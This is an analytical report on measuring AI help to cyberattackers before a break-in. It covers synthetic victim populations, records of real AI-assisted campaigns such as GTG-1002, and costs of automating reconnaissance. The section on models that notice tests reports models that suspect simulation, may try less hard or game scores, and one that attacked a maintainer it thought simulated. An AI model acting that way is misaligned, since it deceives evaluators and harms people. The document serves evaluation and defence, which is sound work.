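The best evidence that invented people can replace real ones comes from SynthPAI, a dataset for testing whether models can infer personal facts from online comments. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was made. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, each with eight attributes such as age, occupation, income and place of birth. Language models then played these people in 103 discussion threads modelled on Reddit, writing 7,823 comments. They were instructed to reflect the profile without stating the attributes outright. GPT-4 marked which attributes a reader could infer from each comment, and a person checked every mark.

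Yukhymenko and colleagues tested whether invented comments looked real by showing 40 people a mixture of invented and real ones. The participants judged 51.9% of them correctly, barely better than guessing. They thought 79% of the invented comments and 83% of the real ones were real. Since they judged comments one at a time, the result does not show that an invented person's whole comment history would look real.

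An earlier study had measured how well language models infer the same attributes from real Reddit comments, but its researchers could not release the data for privacy reasons. In their more important test, Yukhymenko and colleagues repeated that study's main experiment on SynthPAI with 18 models. Accuracy was about 10% lower than on the real comments, and the models ranked in the same order. GPT-4 was the most accurate on both, at 76% on SynthPAI.

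### Simulated phishing victims

A population can also include people who respond to the attacker. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, used a language model to play the victim of a phishing attack. A model first wrote a profile of the victim's occupation, interests, location and cultural background. The model under test then tried, in conversation, to persuade the victim to install malware or reveal company information.

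Wan and colleagues ran 250 of these conversations for each model and had a language model grade them. Four people also graded ten conversations per model, without knowing which model had produced them, on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). The human graders gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. These models are now old, so the method is more interesting than the scores.

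The human and automated grades had a correlation of 0.89, which supports using a model to grade persuasiveness. The correlation is not evidence that the simulated victims behaved like people, because the graders only read the conversations and nobody sent the same messages to real recipients. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The test also didn't require the model to research the victim, so it measured persuasion and not OSINT.

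*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) models phishing as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. The sender and the recipient both use language models. The sender can't see how the recipient reasons, so it guesses how the recipient would respond to each possible message. It chooses the message that would do best if the guess were right, then revises the guess to fit the recipient's actual responses as closely as possible. The game is in equilibrium when neither the message nor the guess needs to change.

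Zhu illustrates this with an invented email to a professor. Zhu assumes that the sender writes this email 94% of the time and that the recipient clicks on it 27% of the time, which gives a success rate of 0.94 × 0.27, or 25.4%. This calculation counts the sender's other emails as failures. If the recipient clicked on all of them, the rate would be 31.4%. The case study explains the theory but provides no evidence about how often real or simulated recipients click.

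### Thin and tidy traces

Simulated people usually have much less text to their name than real ones. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a profiling system on SynthPAI and on 250 real Reddit users. The real users had written an average of 857 posts of 42 words, or about 36,000 words each. SynthPAI's simulated people averaged 26 comments of 19 words, or about 500 words each. A model can read 500 words at once, but with 36,000 it has to pick out the few remarks that matter. Du and colleagues chose active users, so the gap would be smaller for a typical user.

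A real small firm, such as a furniture importer, might appear on as few web pages as an invented one. The tester can check this by counting the public pages about a sample of real small firms, without contacting them, and can then give the invented firms a similar number.

Invented records are also too consistent. Selvam and Ghosh checked 90,000 of their profiles against the rules used to generate them, and every one passed. They point out that this does not make the rules realistic. Their population also matched public statistics on age, education and marital status less closely than they had aimed for. A real business register contains misspelt names and firms that closed years ago, so a tester should add errors like these to some records.

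A test on tidier traces can still be harder. SynthPAI was harder than the real comments, and Yukhymenko and colleagues think this is mainly because real people sometimes state their age, income and location in a single post. A tester therefore can't assume that scores on invented targets are too high, or correct them by a fixed amount.

Lermen and colleagues removed the names from real people's posts, which preserved the messiness of real data. This method works when the hidden answer is a name, but not when it is a firm's willingness to pay a ransom.

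### Cues from the generator

If the model that writes the pages has information about which firms are viable, it may accidentally reveal the answers by describing those firms slightly differently, perhaps by calling more of them "family-run". A related model might share this tendency and pick up the cue without learning anything useful about real firms.

SynthPAI seems to have avoided a large effect of this kind. GPT-4 wrote the profiles and scored highest on the invented comments, but it also scored highest on the real ones. If writing the profiles had given it a large advantage, its accuracy should have fallen less than other models' did from the real comments to the invented ones, but Yukhymenko and colleagues found that the fall was consistent across models. The invented web can't be checked this way because Shah and Ozgur had no real version to compare it with. GPT-5 wrote its pages,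 and all six models they tested came from OpenAI.

The simplest precaution is to withhold the answers from the language model that writes the text. The tester's program decides which firms are viable targets and which traces they show, then passes the model only the traces. The model can then write "the server runs an old version" without being told whether the firm would be a good target.

The tester can also build two populations, each with a model from a different company. Suppose model A finds 40 viable firms in the population written by its own developer's model and 34 in the other, while model B finds 33 and 37. Model A leads by seven firms in the first and trails by three in the second. A tester with only one population would have reported a clear winner, but which model won would have depended on which company's model wrote the population.

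### Victims who don't respond like people

Simulated victims can miss real effects or produce false ones. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replace people with language models in behavioural research. In the largest comparison, covering 156 published experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A test on simulated recipients might well find that personalised emails work better than general ones even if this isn't true of real people.

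Simulations also tend to exaggerate the size of effects. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) notes that they may get the direction of an effect right but not its strength. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), however, reports that OpenAI's o3 persuaded human targets in ways that had failed with a bot programmed to be rational, so a test with rational simulated victims would have understated how well o3 could persuade people.

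For target selection, the most serious problem may be that simulated answers vary too little. In a real group of 1,000 employees, 50 might click on almost anything while the rest almost never click. In a simulated group of the same size, each employee might have a 5% chance of clicking. Both groups have a click rate of about 5%, but an attacker who can recognise the 50 careless employees gains a great deal from choosing targets in the real group and nothing in the simulated one, where everyone is equally likely to click. A tester who checked only the average click rate would miss this difference.

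Researchers have tried to add variety by giving simulated recipients different personality traits, according to *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?* (2025). However, *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) warns that simulated answers also change with the wording of the question, the order of the options and the format of the reply. Some of the variety would then come from the tester's instructions rather than the simulated recipients.

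The ranking test for the 10,000 firms doesn't need simulated conversations, since the tester decides in advance which firms would pay. But the 25% figure and its link to backups are still assumptions about how managers behave under extortion, and the tester has less evidence for them than for anything else in the population.

### Models that notice the test

Models increasingly suspect that their surroundings are simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested eight models on 100 hacking challenges that another language model helped simulate. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in fewer than 10%. A closed set of web pages written before the test should arouse less suspicion than replies generated during it, because the pages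 don't change between visits.

Sometimes a model can tell from the task alone that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests that this may be unavoidable for high-stakes tasks that models rarely meet in ordinary use. Ranking 10,000 firms as ransom targets is such a task. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes tests that replay real conversations and reduce models' suspicion to nearly the level seen in normal use. To replay real conversations about target selection, a tester would need records of criminals asking for such rankings, which few people outside the AI companies have.

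A model that suspects a test might refuse or try less hard, which would lower its score. It might also score higher by guessing the tester's intentions instead of using evidence about the firms. Mythos 5 had attacked a software maintainer it believed was simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether that person was real. In some answers, a model wrongly argued that a file of instructions for AI coding assistants must be bait left by the designer of an exercise. Real programmers keep such files too. In an invented population, however, a designer has planted every clue, so a model that reasons this way could score well on the 10,000 firms even though the same reasoning would not help it against real ones.

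The tester can look for this by reading the model's reasoning, where available, and comparing scores between runs in which the model mentions a test and runs in which it doesn't. The comparison is imperfect because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

### Names that belong to someone

Any large set of invented people will include some who match real ones. Selvam and Ghosh screened their 100,000 profiles against about 684,000 notable people listed in Wikidata, looking for the same name and either the same birth year or the same birth city. They found 342 possible matches. At the screen's intended error rate, about 20 of these would be false alarms, so most are probably real coincidences. They did not check for matches with people who are not notable, because no suitable register exists and creating one would threaten privacy. Firms are easier to check, since many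 countries publish registers of company names.

Internet addresses can cause more direct harm, because if a test network leaks, a model looking for an invented company may reach a real one with the same domain. This happened in one of Anthropic's tests. Selvam and Ghosh gave their invented people email addresses ending in ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can own them. This is safe, but any model that knows the standard can recognize the addresses as invented. Buying ordinary-looking domains instead would cost about $100,000 a year for 10,000 firms, at $10 each. If the test only involves reading pages, a cheaper choice is to keep the ".example" endings and measure on a small sample whether they change the rankings.

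### Calibration against volunteers

Running the same task on a small group of real targets who have agreed to take part would show how much these problems matter. An auditor could check whether each firm has an exploitable weakness, how much cash it holds and whether its backups work, but not whether it would pay a ransom.

Even 600 volunteer firms would include too few viable ones to compare rankings. But if the volunteers resembled other firms, which is optimistic, about 60 would have a weakness, 240 would have enough cash and 150 would lack good backups. The tester should therefore compare how well models detect each of these properties in the real firms and in the invented ones.

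The next step is to check whether the models rank in the same order on both groups. Three models would do so by chance one time in six, and five models one time in 120. SynthPAI's agreement across 18 models can't be due to chance, but it may simply reflect general ability. Newer and larger models are better at most things, and an arithmetic test might have put the 18 in a similar order. Agreement is more convincing among models of similar general ability, or when the questions that are hard for real targets are also hard for the invented ones. SynthPAI did fairly well on this second check. GPT-4's accuracy on each of the eight attributes was within 12.5 percentage points of its accuracy on the real comments.

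If the orderings agree, the tester can reasonably use the invented firms to decide which of two models is better at the task, or whether a new model has improved. But a model that finds 45 viable invented firms would not necessarily find 45 real ones. Agreement is also weak evidence about firms that differ from the volunteers, or about a model that saw the invented population during training.

Estimating a real rate requires a further correction, which Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. The researcher simulates everyone, collects real answers from a few people, and subtracts the simulation's average error for those few from the simulated average for everyone. Suppose 18% of 10,000 simulated employees click on a test email. Among 200 volunteers, 9% of the real people click, compared with 17% of their simulated versions. The simulation is eight percentage points too high for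 the volunteers, so the corrected estimate for everyone is 10%.

This estimate is unbiased only if the volunteers are a random sample of the people the tester wants to know about. To be useful, the simulation must also predict which individuals will click. If the simulated clicks had no relation to the real ones, the standard error of the corrected estimate would be about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the volunteers' answers alone, and the tester would do better to discard the simulation.

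High accuracy does not remove the need for the correction. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model's labels were right 90% of the time, yet the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when errors are more common in one of the groups being compared. In a test of target selection, a simulation that made rich firms slightly too gullible and poor ones too cautious would have the same effect.

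### Who should hold a population

Yukhymenko and colleagues published SynthPAI in full so that anyone could repeat and extend their work. They acknowledge that someone could use it to train models to infer personal facts. A published population also soon enters the training data of new models, which may then memorize the answers. Selvam and Ghosh published their generator along with the data, so testers can create new simulated people when the old ones become known, though a model could still learn the generator's rules.

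Other researchers have released less. Shah and Ozgur withheld much of their invented web because others could use the method to mass-produce believable falsehoods. Irregular has published no scores from its private scenarios, so outsiders can't tell whether its simulated employees respond to deception as real ones would.

A realistic population gives a stronger reason for secrecy. The 10,000 firms would give attackers many examples labelled with the right answers, which Herley thought they lacked. Simulated people who respond to messages could be even more useful. *AgentPhishing* (2026) describes a method that improves phishing emails by using the reactions of the AI email agents that receive them, and Zhu's sender learns from its recipient in much the same way. Successful calibration increases the risk, because an attacker then knows that practice on the invented targets is likely to help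 against real ones.

An independent body such as AISI is probably best placed to hold the simulated firms. It could publish the construction method and a few sample firms, let outside auditors inspect the rest, and give developers only their scores. It would have to limit how often each developer can submit a ranking, because a developer could otherwise swap one firm at a time, watch whether the score changed, and work out which firms are viable.

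Even then, the population would not stay secret for long, because when a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every page the model reads. The holder could require the developer to delete these records, or could run the model on the holder's own computers if the developer agrees to hand the model over. Otherwise, the holder should use each population only once and generate new firms for the next test.

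## What records of real attacks show about these phases

Criminals and spies research, scan and attack real organisations without permission. Records of what they did could therefore show what closed tests leave out, such as how attackers with AI choose their victims and whether hosting companies stop them. AI companies hold some of these records, because they can see what attackers asked their models to do. Security firms hold others, from victims' networks and the servers that attackers used.

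### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to classify. They summarised what each remaining account had done, extracted the attack techniques from the summary and matched them to the MITRE matrix. This produced 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics then in the matrix. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

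The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score allots up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could contribute to the harm and how easily the attacker could automate it, and up to 30 for actual or potential consequences. Claude graded technical skill from the attackers' prompts and use of tools. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though Anthropic may also have become better at detecting dangerous accounts.

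The most common family of techniques was Develop Capabilities, which 574 accounts (69%) used. Of these, 560 were developing malware. Develop Capabilities belongs to Resource Development, the MITRE tactic that also includes attack infrastructure, but the 69% doesn't measure how many attackers used AI to set up servers and domains. MITRE lists renting infrastructure and creating accounts as separate techniques, and Guru and colleagues give no figure for either. They do mention scripts for managing accounts automatically, and say that more of the specialised attackers built command servers in the second half of the year.

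They give no figure for Reconnaissance either. Readers can infer only that it presumably appeared in fewer than 84.4% of accounts, which was the share for evading defences, the most common tactic.

The results could not include target selection, because every observation had to fit a category in the MITRE matrix, and the matrix has none for choosing victims. If a user had asked Claude to rank 10,000 firms as ransom targets, the analysis would probably have recorded the request as gathering information about organisations. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the matrix does not capture autonomous target selection, and Anthropic is discussing changes to the matrix with MITRE.

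### Early use and high scores

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models more in the early stages of an attack than in the later ones. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others on the victim's network). Lateral movement, stealing data, gaining higher privileges and causing damage together made up 8.7% of the observations.

"Early" here mostly means writing and disguising malware, not researching victims. The labels also don't reliably indicate when an activity happened. In 55.9% of accounts, the researchers recorded a technique for collecting data from a compromised machine, which an attacker can do only after breaking in. Many of these attackers were probably asking for malware that could collect data later. If so, the label describes the code's purpose, and the attacker may never have used the code.

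Lateral movement was nevertheless the best marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts had a mean score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. The scoring method makes such a gap likely, so it is weak evidence that AI does less harm before a break-in than after one. Up to 30 points depend on consequences, and an attacker moving through a victim's network has already caused some. An attacker who used Claude only to choose victims well, then broke in with other tools, would leave Anthropic little harm to score. Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score and found that the ranking of accounts hardly changed, but this check does not address the points for consequences.

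### GTG-1002

One attacker, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic reported the attacker's espionage campaign in November 2025. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. It stood out because it connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary penetration-testing tools, so that Claude could run an attack instead of just giving advice.

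Claude scanned and mapped dozens of internet-facing services and decided what to examine next without waiting for instructions. These services belonged to real organisations, so the campaign is better evidence that a model can map an attack surface than any result from a closed network. But it doesn't measure how well Claude did this, because Guru and colleagues do not say how many exposed systems Claude missed or attributed to the wrong owner.

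People set the strategy, which probably included choosing which governments and critical infrastructure to attack. They also directed the final download of stolen data. The attackers built the system that connected Claude to its tools, but the analysis does not describe how they obtained domains, servers or accounts.

### CyberStrikeAI in Japan

In October 2026, an unidentified attacker used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source program for penetration testing, against organisations in Japan. The program divides an attack among 44 AI agents, from reconnaissance to running command servers, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). *CyberStrikeAI Deployed in Over 600 FortiGate Attacks Targeting 55 Countries* (Apostol, 2026) links the program to an earlier campaign against Fortinet firewalls.

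Researchers at TrendAI, Trend Micro's business-security division, examined the attacker's server and found identically formatted reports on at least 19 organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. The uniform format suggests that the software did most of the reconnaissance and wrote the reports. It checked these organisations for weaknesses but may have broken into far fewer of them.

TrendAI also studied two servers from other attacks, in which people did more of the work. One attacker used a language model for planning and writing tools. The other was experienced and used AI only to help write tools. It ran at least six campaigns between January and October, attacking exposed remote-access devices wherever it found them.

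The servers held lists of targets, but The Hacker News does not report whether a person or a model compiled them. Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) notes that attackers still get in through outdated exposed systems and configuration mistakes. An attacker who chooses targets by these weaknesses alone does not need to judge which firms are rich or would pay. The ranker that sorted the 10,000 firms by outdated software also selected this way, and it found about 13 viable ones.

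### The exploit_agent server

Google's researchers found a more automated system, which they call exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system compares versions of widely used software from before and after each security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, then writes and runs an exploit for it (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Two months earlier, Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks of this kind on real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

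Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that attackers managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which does not include choosing victims or setting up the server. Otto quotes this passage but makes the broader claim that no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion.

Data from victims suggested a focus on French media, entertainment and education websites. A program that attacked every site with the vulnerable software would not hit French sites disproportionately unless the software was unusually popular in France. So somebody probably gave the program a list of targets or a rule for choosing them, but the press accounts do not identify who.

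A person also seems to have supplied the access to AI models. Riley reports that the configuration file contains a comment in Russian with instructions to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". The wording suggests that a chatbot may have helped write the file. If so, AI helped configure the infrastructure, though a person still had to obtain the server and the keys.

### Unit 42's campaigns

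Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published two relevant investigations in November 2026. The broader one, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), covers more than ten campaigns between July and September, according to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026). In each campaign, attackers planted a web shell, a small program that lets them run commands on a web server, and then handed control to an AI agent. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes.

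Faisal describes part of that agent's work as reconnaissance, but MITRE would call it Discovery because the agent was already inside the victim's network. The attackers had chosen the victim and found a vulnerable website before the agent took over, so these campaigns provide little evidence about AI in the pre-compromise phases.

The second investigation, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), concerns Cairn, another open-source system of AI agents. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) reports that human operators ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and accessed systems or data at 10 of them. Since the victims worked on American defence policy, semiconductors and civil society, someone probably chose them for political or industrial reasons. The investigators couldn't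 match every operation to a target, so 10 out of 19 is not a reliable success rate.

### Talos and the 656,857 targets

The record closest to the ransomware group's problem comes from Talos, the security research group of the American company Cisco. In *Countering AI with AI*, Chen (2026) analysed 6,360 files, including target lists, attack scripts and logs, from a server that an attacker called UAT-10147 had left exposed. The lists covered 656,857 systems. Chen classifies 20,427 of them, about one in 32, as of high interest to the attacker, compared with the one firm in fifty that the ransomware group in the example chose.

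Chen found extensive scanning but much less evidence of successful break-ins. The two counts don't show how many of the 20,427 systems were worth attacking, or how many better targets were among the rest. They also don't distinguish a model's work from that of a person using a spreadsheet.

Chen found strong signs of AI authorship in 209 files, about 3% of the total. The true share may be much higher, because the evidence for the other files was mixed or inconclusive. Talos used language models to help with the analysis, and found that the models' judgements about who had written a file needed much more human checking than their summaries did.

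| Campaign | Choice of victims | Reconnaissance from outside | Attack infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Probably people | Claude, with people giving direction | People connected Claude to its tools |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan | From target lists of unclear origin | AI agents | AI agents ran the command servers |
| exploit_agent | Probably a list or rule from the operator | AI found flaws in software; how it found the websites is unclear | A person probably supplied the access keys |
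| Web-shell campaigns (Unit 42) | Made before the AI agent took over | Done before the AI agent took over | No clear role for AI |
| UAT-10147 | From very large target lists | Scanning with AI support | Some AI-written scripts on the attacker's server |

There is no clear evidence that a model chose the victims in any of these campaigns. *Threat groups enhance cyberattack capabilities with AI* (Jones, 2026) reports Google's September finding that AI allows criminal and state-linked groups to find new targets. Finding new targets could mean judging which organisations are valuable, or just scanning for vulnerable machines.

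### Who gets caught

An AI company sees an attacker's requests but often not the results. For example, Riley describes a contractor who used Google's Gemini to help build a platform designed to run more than 100,000 social media accounts. The platform was for spreading political influence, but attackers who need many accounts also have to keep them from being blocked. Google can see from the requests what the contractor was trying to build, but not how many of the accounts the social networks blocked.

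The company also sees only the use of its own models. The exploit_agent system used several leading models and others running on local hardware, so each provider would have seen only a fraction of the requests and none of those sent to the local models. TrendAI does not know which models the attackers in Japan used.

Providers catch some kinds of misuse more easily than others. Suppose 1,000 malicious accounts use a model to research companies' staff and 100 use it to write malware. Research on staff looks like ordinary sales work, so the provider might catch 2% of the accounts doing it and 60% of those writing malware. Its records would contain 20 accounts doing research and 60 writing malware, so malware would seem three times as common as research when it was a tenth as common. A difference like this could partly explain why malware is prominent in Anthropic's data.

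Security firms' records are incomplete in a different way, because the firms mostly learn of attacks that succeeded or were easy to notice. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports Google's view that current AI attack tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. An attacker who spent a month using a model to read public documents about three companies would leave almost no traces. TrendAI, Google and Talos also relied on servers that attackers had left exposed, a mistake careful attackers rarely make.

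Most of these investigators sell protection against the attacks they describe. Unit 42's page for its November review lists 15 of the company's own products and services above the text, and Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the findings together with its AI defence product. The companies therefore have a reason to emphasise what is new and alarming, though this doesn't make their findings false. It does make their less dramatic conclusions more credible. For example, Trend Micro says that the ways attackers get in have not changed, and Chen reports that most of the scanning led to no confirmed break-in.

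### Decoys and server counts

Honeypots, or decoy systems, avoid some of these biases. A honeypot records everyone who connects to it, including attackers who fail, regardless of which company's model they use. Ordinary customers have no reason to visit, so most of the traffic comes from scanners, researchers and attackers.

It is harder to tell whether AI sent the traffic. Speed alone does not show this, since ordinary scanning programs are also fast. A decoy could display a written instruction that a conventional scanner would ignore but a language model might follow. Unit 42 found that AI agents left section headings and notes on their reasoning in their scripts, but a decoy would record this evidence only if an agent broke into it and ran a script there.

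Decoys work best against attackers who aren't selective. In 2026, GreyNoise, a company that monitors scanning with sensors across the internet, tracked an unselective campaign that hit hundreds of organisations through flaws in print-management software. Riley reports that the attackers probably used language models to write their exploits.

But better target selection would make attackers harder to count with decoys. Suppose 100 of 10,000 exposed systems are decoys. An attacker who scans everything will touch all 100. One who studies public records and contacts only the 200 most promising systems will touch about two, if the decoys look like the other systems. Defenders would see 98% less activity and might conclude that the danger had fallen, although the attacker had become more skilled.

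OSINT usually doesn't touch the victim's systems. To detect it, a company could publish an invented employee's email address on a single web page. Any message to that address would show that somebody had collected it, but not whether a person, a simple program or a language model had read the page.

Investigators can also count the attackers' own servers. Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, which has no product to sell, did this with help from foreign security firms. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that about 1,000 suspected servers had been online since October, and that the centre was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Most ran AI attack platforms such as ARTEX, a penetration-testing tool. According to Markovic, the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August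 against organisations in finance, healthcare, government and other sectors.

These figures are good evidence that attackers have set up a lot of infrastructure for AI-driven scanning. They don't show how many attackers there are, since one group can run many servers, or how many victims each server reached. They also don't show whether AI helped to rent the servers or how much the scanning adds to overall risk.

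### Questions that still need tests

Records can establish that something happens outside the laboratory. GTG-1002 alone shows that attackers use AI to map real organisations' exposed systems, which a test on a simulated network could not have shown. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed a similar attack in July 2026, in which AI agents mapped 21 connected government systems and compromised 85 accounts. Records also show which tools attackers prefer and which weaknesses they exploit.

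None of these records includes a complete list of a victim's exposed systems, so nobody can calculate what share of those systems Claude found in the GTG-1002 campaign. Investigators also rarely learn which claims in profiles of people were false, so they usually can't measure how accurate the profiles were.

The records also cannot measure uplift, because nobody can observe the same attack without AI. Comparing the three Japanese cases doesn't solve this, because the attackers differed in skill, tools and aims as well as in how much they used AI. AI did most of the work in one case and very little in another, and the attacker who relied least on AI ran at least six campaigns.

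Records are weakest on target selection, but the UAT-10147 files could support a partial test. An investigator could randomly sample 500 of the 20,427 high-interest systems and 500 from the rest of the lists. Archived data from device search engines would show how many in each sample were running vulnerable software at the time, without contacting the owners. A much higher number in the high-interest sample would mean that the attacker was better than chance at finding weak systems. It would not show whether the owners were worth attacking or whether a model had chosen the targets.

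AI companies could answer other questions from data they already hold. Anthropic could publish the shares of accounts that used Claude for reconnaissance, for renting servers and for creating accounts, and add a label for choosing victims. Testers could then build their simulations around what attackers ask for. But a low share could mean either that attackers seldom want such help or that Anthropic seldom notices them getting it.

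## The argument that scale and automation matter most before the break-in

Records show that attackers use AI before the break-in, but not how much this adds to the total harm. People who expect it to add a lot usually argue from labour, in four steps:

1. Researching people, mapping systems, choosing victims and setting up infrastructure take up much of an attacker's working time.
2. Attackers have to repeat most of this work for each new victim.
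3. AI can do the work at very little cost.
4. Attackers with the same money and staff will therefore attack more victims, even if no single attack becomes more likely to succeed.

Rodriguez and colleagues call this effect "throughput uplift", an increase in the scale and speed of attacks. They distinguish it from "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. They think AI's main danger in this field is that it could sharply reduce the time, money or skill needed for stages of an attack that once required a lot of them.

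The claim that AI is cheap is well supported, at least for profiles of people, which Heiding and colleagues' agent produced for a few cents each. The claim that the work must be repeated for each target is only partly true. Each person needs a new profile, but ordinary scanners already map thousands of firms at once, and one server can support several attacks. Even if both claims were entirely true, attacks would become much more common only if the saved labour were a large share of the total cost and nothing else limited attackers.

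### More attacks and better attacks

Suppose the ransomware group used to research 1,000 firms and attack 200 of them. If research became ten times cheaper, the group could research 10,000 firms for the same money. It could still attack 200, but choose one firm in fifty instead of one in five, so more of its targets would be viable. Or it could keep researching 1,000 firms and spend the savings on more attacks.

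A count of attacks would reveal an increase in their number but not an improvement in target selection. More attacks would set off more alarms, but better selection would make defenders' losses more expensive without changing the number of alarms.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that AI in early 2025 mainly increased attackers' speed and scale. Their tests measured only how many challenges a model solved, so they don't establish this. Their survey of costs is more relevant to the claim.

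### The cost of thirteen major attacks

Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat thirteen famous attacks. These included Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, and the data breaches at Target and Equifax. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. They estimated the days of work and any direct expenses for each phase of the kill chain.

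Two experts estimated the costs of seven of the attacks. For the other six, one expert made the estimates and another commented on them. The researchers converted working days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Attacks for the price of one if this phase were free |
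|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.94% | 1.56 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | 1.24 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | 1.21 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | 1.11 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | 1.09 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | 1.07 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | 1.03 |

The last column is calculated from each phase's share of the cost. If reconnaissance takes 19.2% of the cost and becomes free, each attack costs 80.8% of what it did before. The same budget then buys 1/(1 − 0.192), or about 1.24 times as many attacks, which is the most that AI could achieve by automating reconnaissance alone. Free weaponisation would buy 1.56 times as many. Making both free would buy 2.23 times as many, since together they account for more than half the cost.

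On these figures, the scale argument is weak. Even perfect automation of reconnaissance would increase the number of attacks by only a quarter, and automating exploit and malware development would increase it more.

Phishing may already be evidence against this argument. Writing phishing emails is repetitive work too, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda observed that reported phishing did not surge after ChatGPT made writing them almost free. If writing made up only 5% of an operation's cost, making it free would allow only about 5% more attacks on the same budget.

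The survey's averages hide large differences between attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues say they averaged the costs of weaponisation and reconnaissance over the attacks in which these were bottlenecks. But the averages almost certainly cover all thirteen attacks, because the seven shares add up to about 100% and four of them are below 10%, which would be impossible if each average covered only bottlenecks. If so, reconnaissance must have averaged between 27% and 36% of the cost in the seven attacks where it was a bottleneck, since it took less than 10% in each of the other six. For attacks with a share in that range, free reconnaissance would let an attacker carry out between 1.4 and 1.6 times as many on the same budget.

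A single case can also greatly change an average. Excluding SolarWinds lowers the average cost of the final phase, actions on objectives, from $525,000 to $16,500. In SolarWinds, a 2020 espionage campaign, attackers hid malicious code in a software company's updates.

The survey doesn't measure target selection or attack infrastructure separately, because neither has its own phase in the kill chain. Rodriguez and colleagues don't say where the experts counted the work of renting servers and registering domains. The experts listed infrastructure among the direct expenses, but the paper doesn't report those expenses separately or make clear whether the shares include them.

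Criminals also pay much less for labour than Google does. Reconnaissance cost an average of $44,800 in the survey, or about 22 days of work if a year has 250 working days. At $30,000 a year, which Murray and colleagues assume for a Russian cyber professional, the same work would cost about $2,700. Cheaper labour would change the shares because attackers also buy tools and servers at market prices, so the labour that AI could save would be a smaller part of a criminal's budget than of Google's.

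### Why mass campaigns are different

Most of the thirteen attackers had a particular victim or kind of information in mind, and built much of the attack for that purpose. A group that attacks hundreds of similar firms can write its malware once and use it on all of them. The weaponisation work per victim then shrinks as the campaign grows, but the group still has to research each new firm. The survey's shares therefore don't apply to mass campaigns.

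The result could be very different for the ransomware group. At one hour per firm and $20 an hour, researching all 10,000 firms would cost $200,000, and the 200 attempts would cost another $20,000. Research would take 91% of the budget, mostly for firms that the group never attacks. If AI made the research free, the same $220,000 would pay for 2,200 attempts, or eleven times as many. The group would gain little by making them all in one country, which has only 100 viable firms, but it could repeat the research and attempts in ten other countries of the same size.

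That example assumes an hour of human research on every firm. If the group spent only five minutes on each, research would take 45% of the budget, and eliminating it would allow 1.8 times as many attacks. The result depends almost entirely on how much time criminals now spend on research, and nobody appears to have measured this for mass campaigns.

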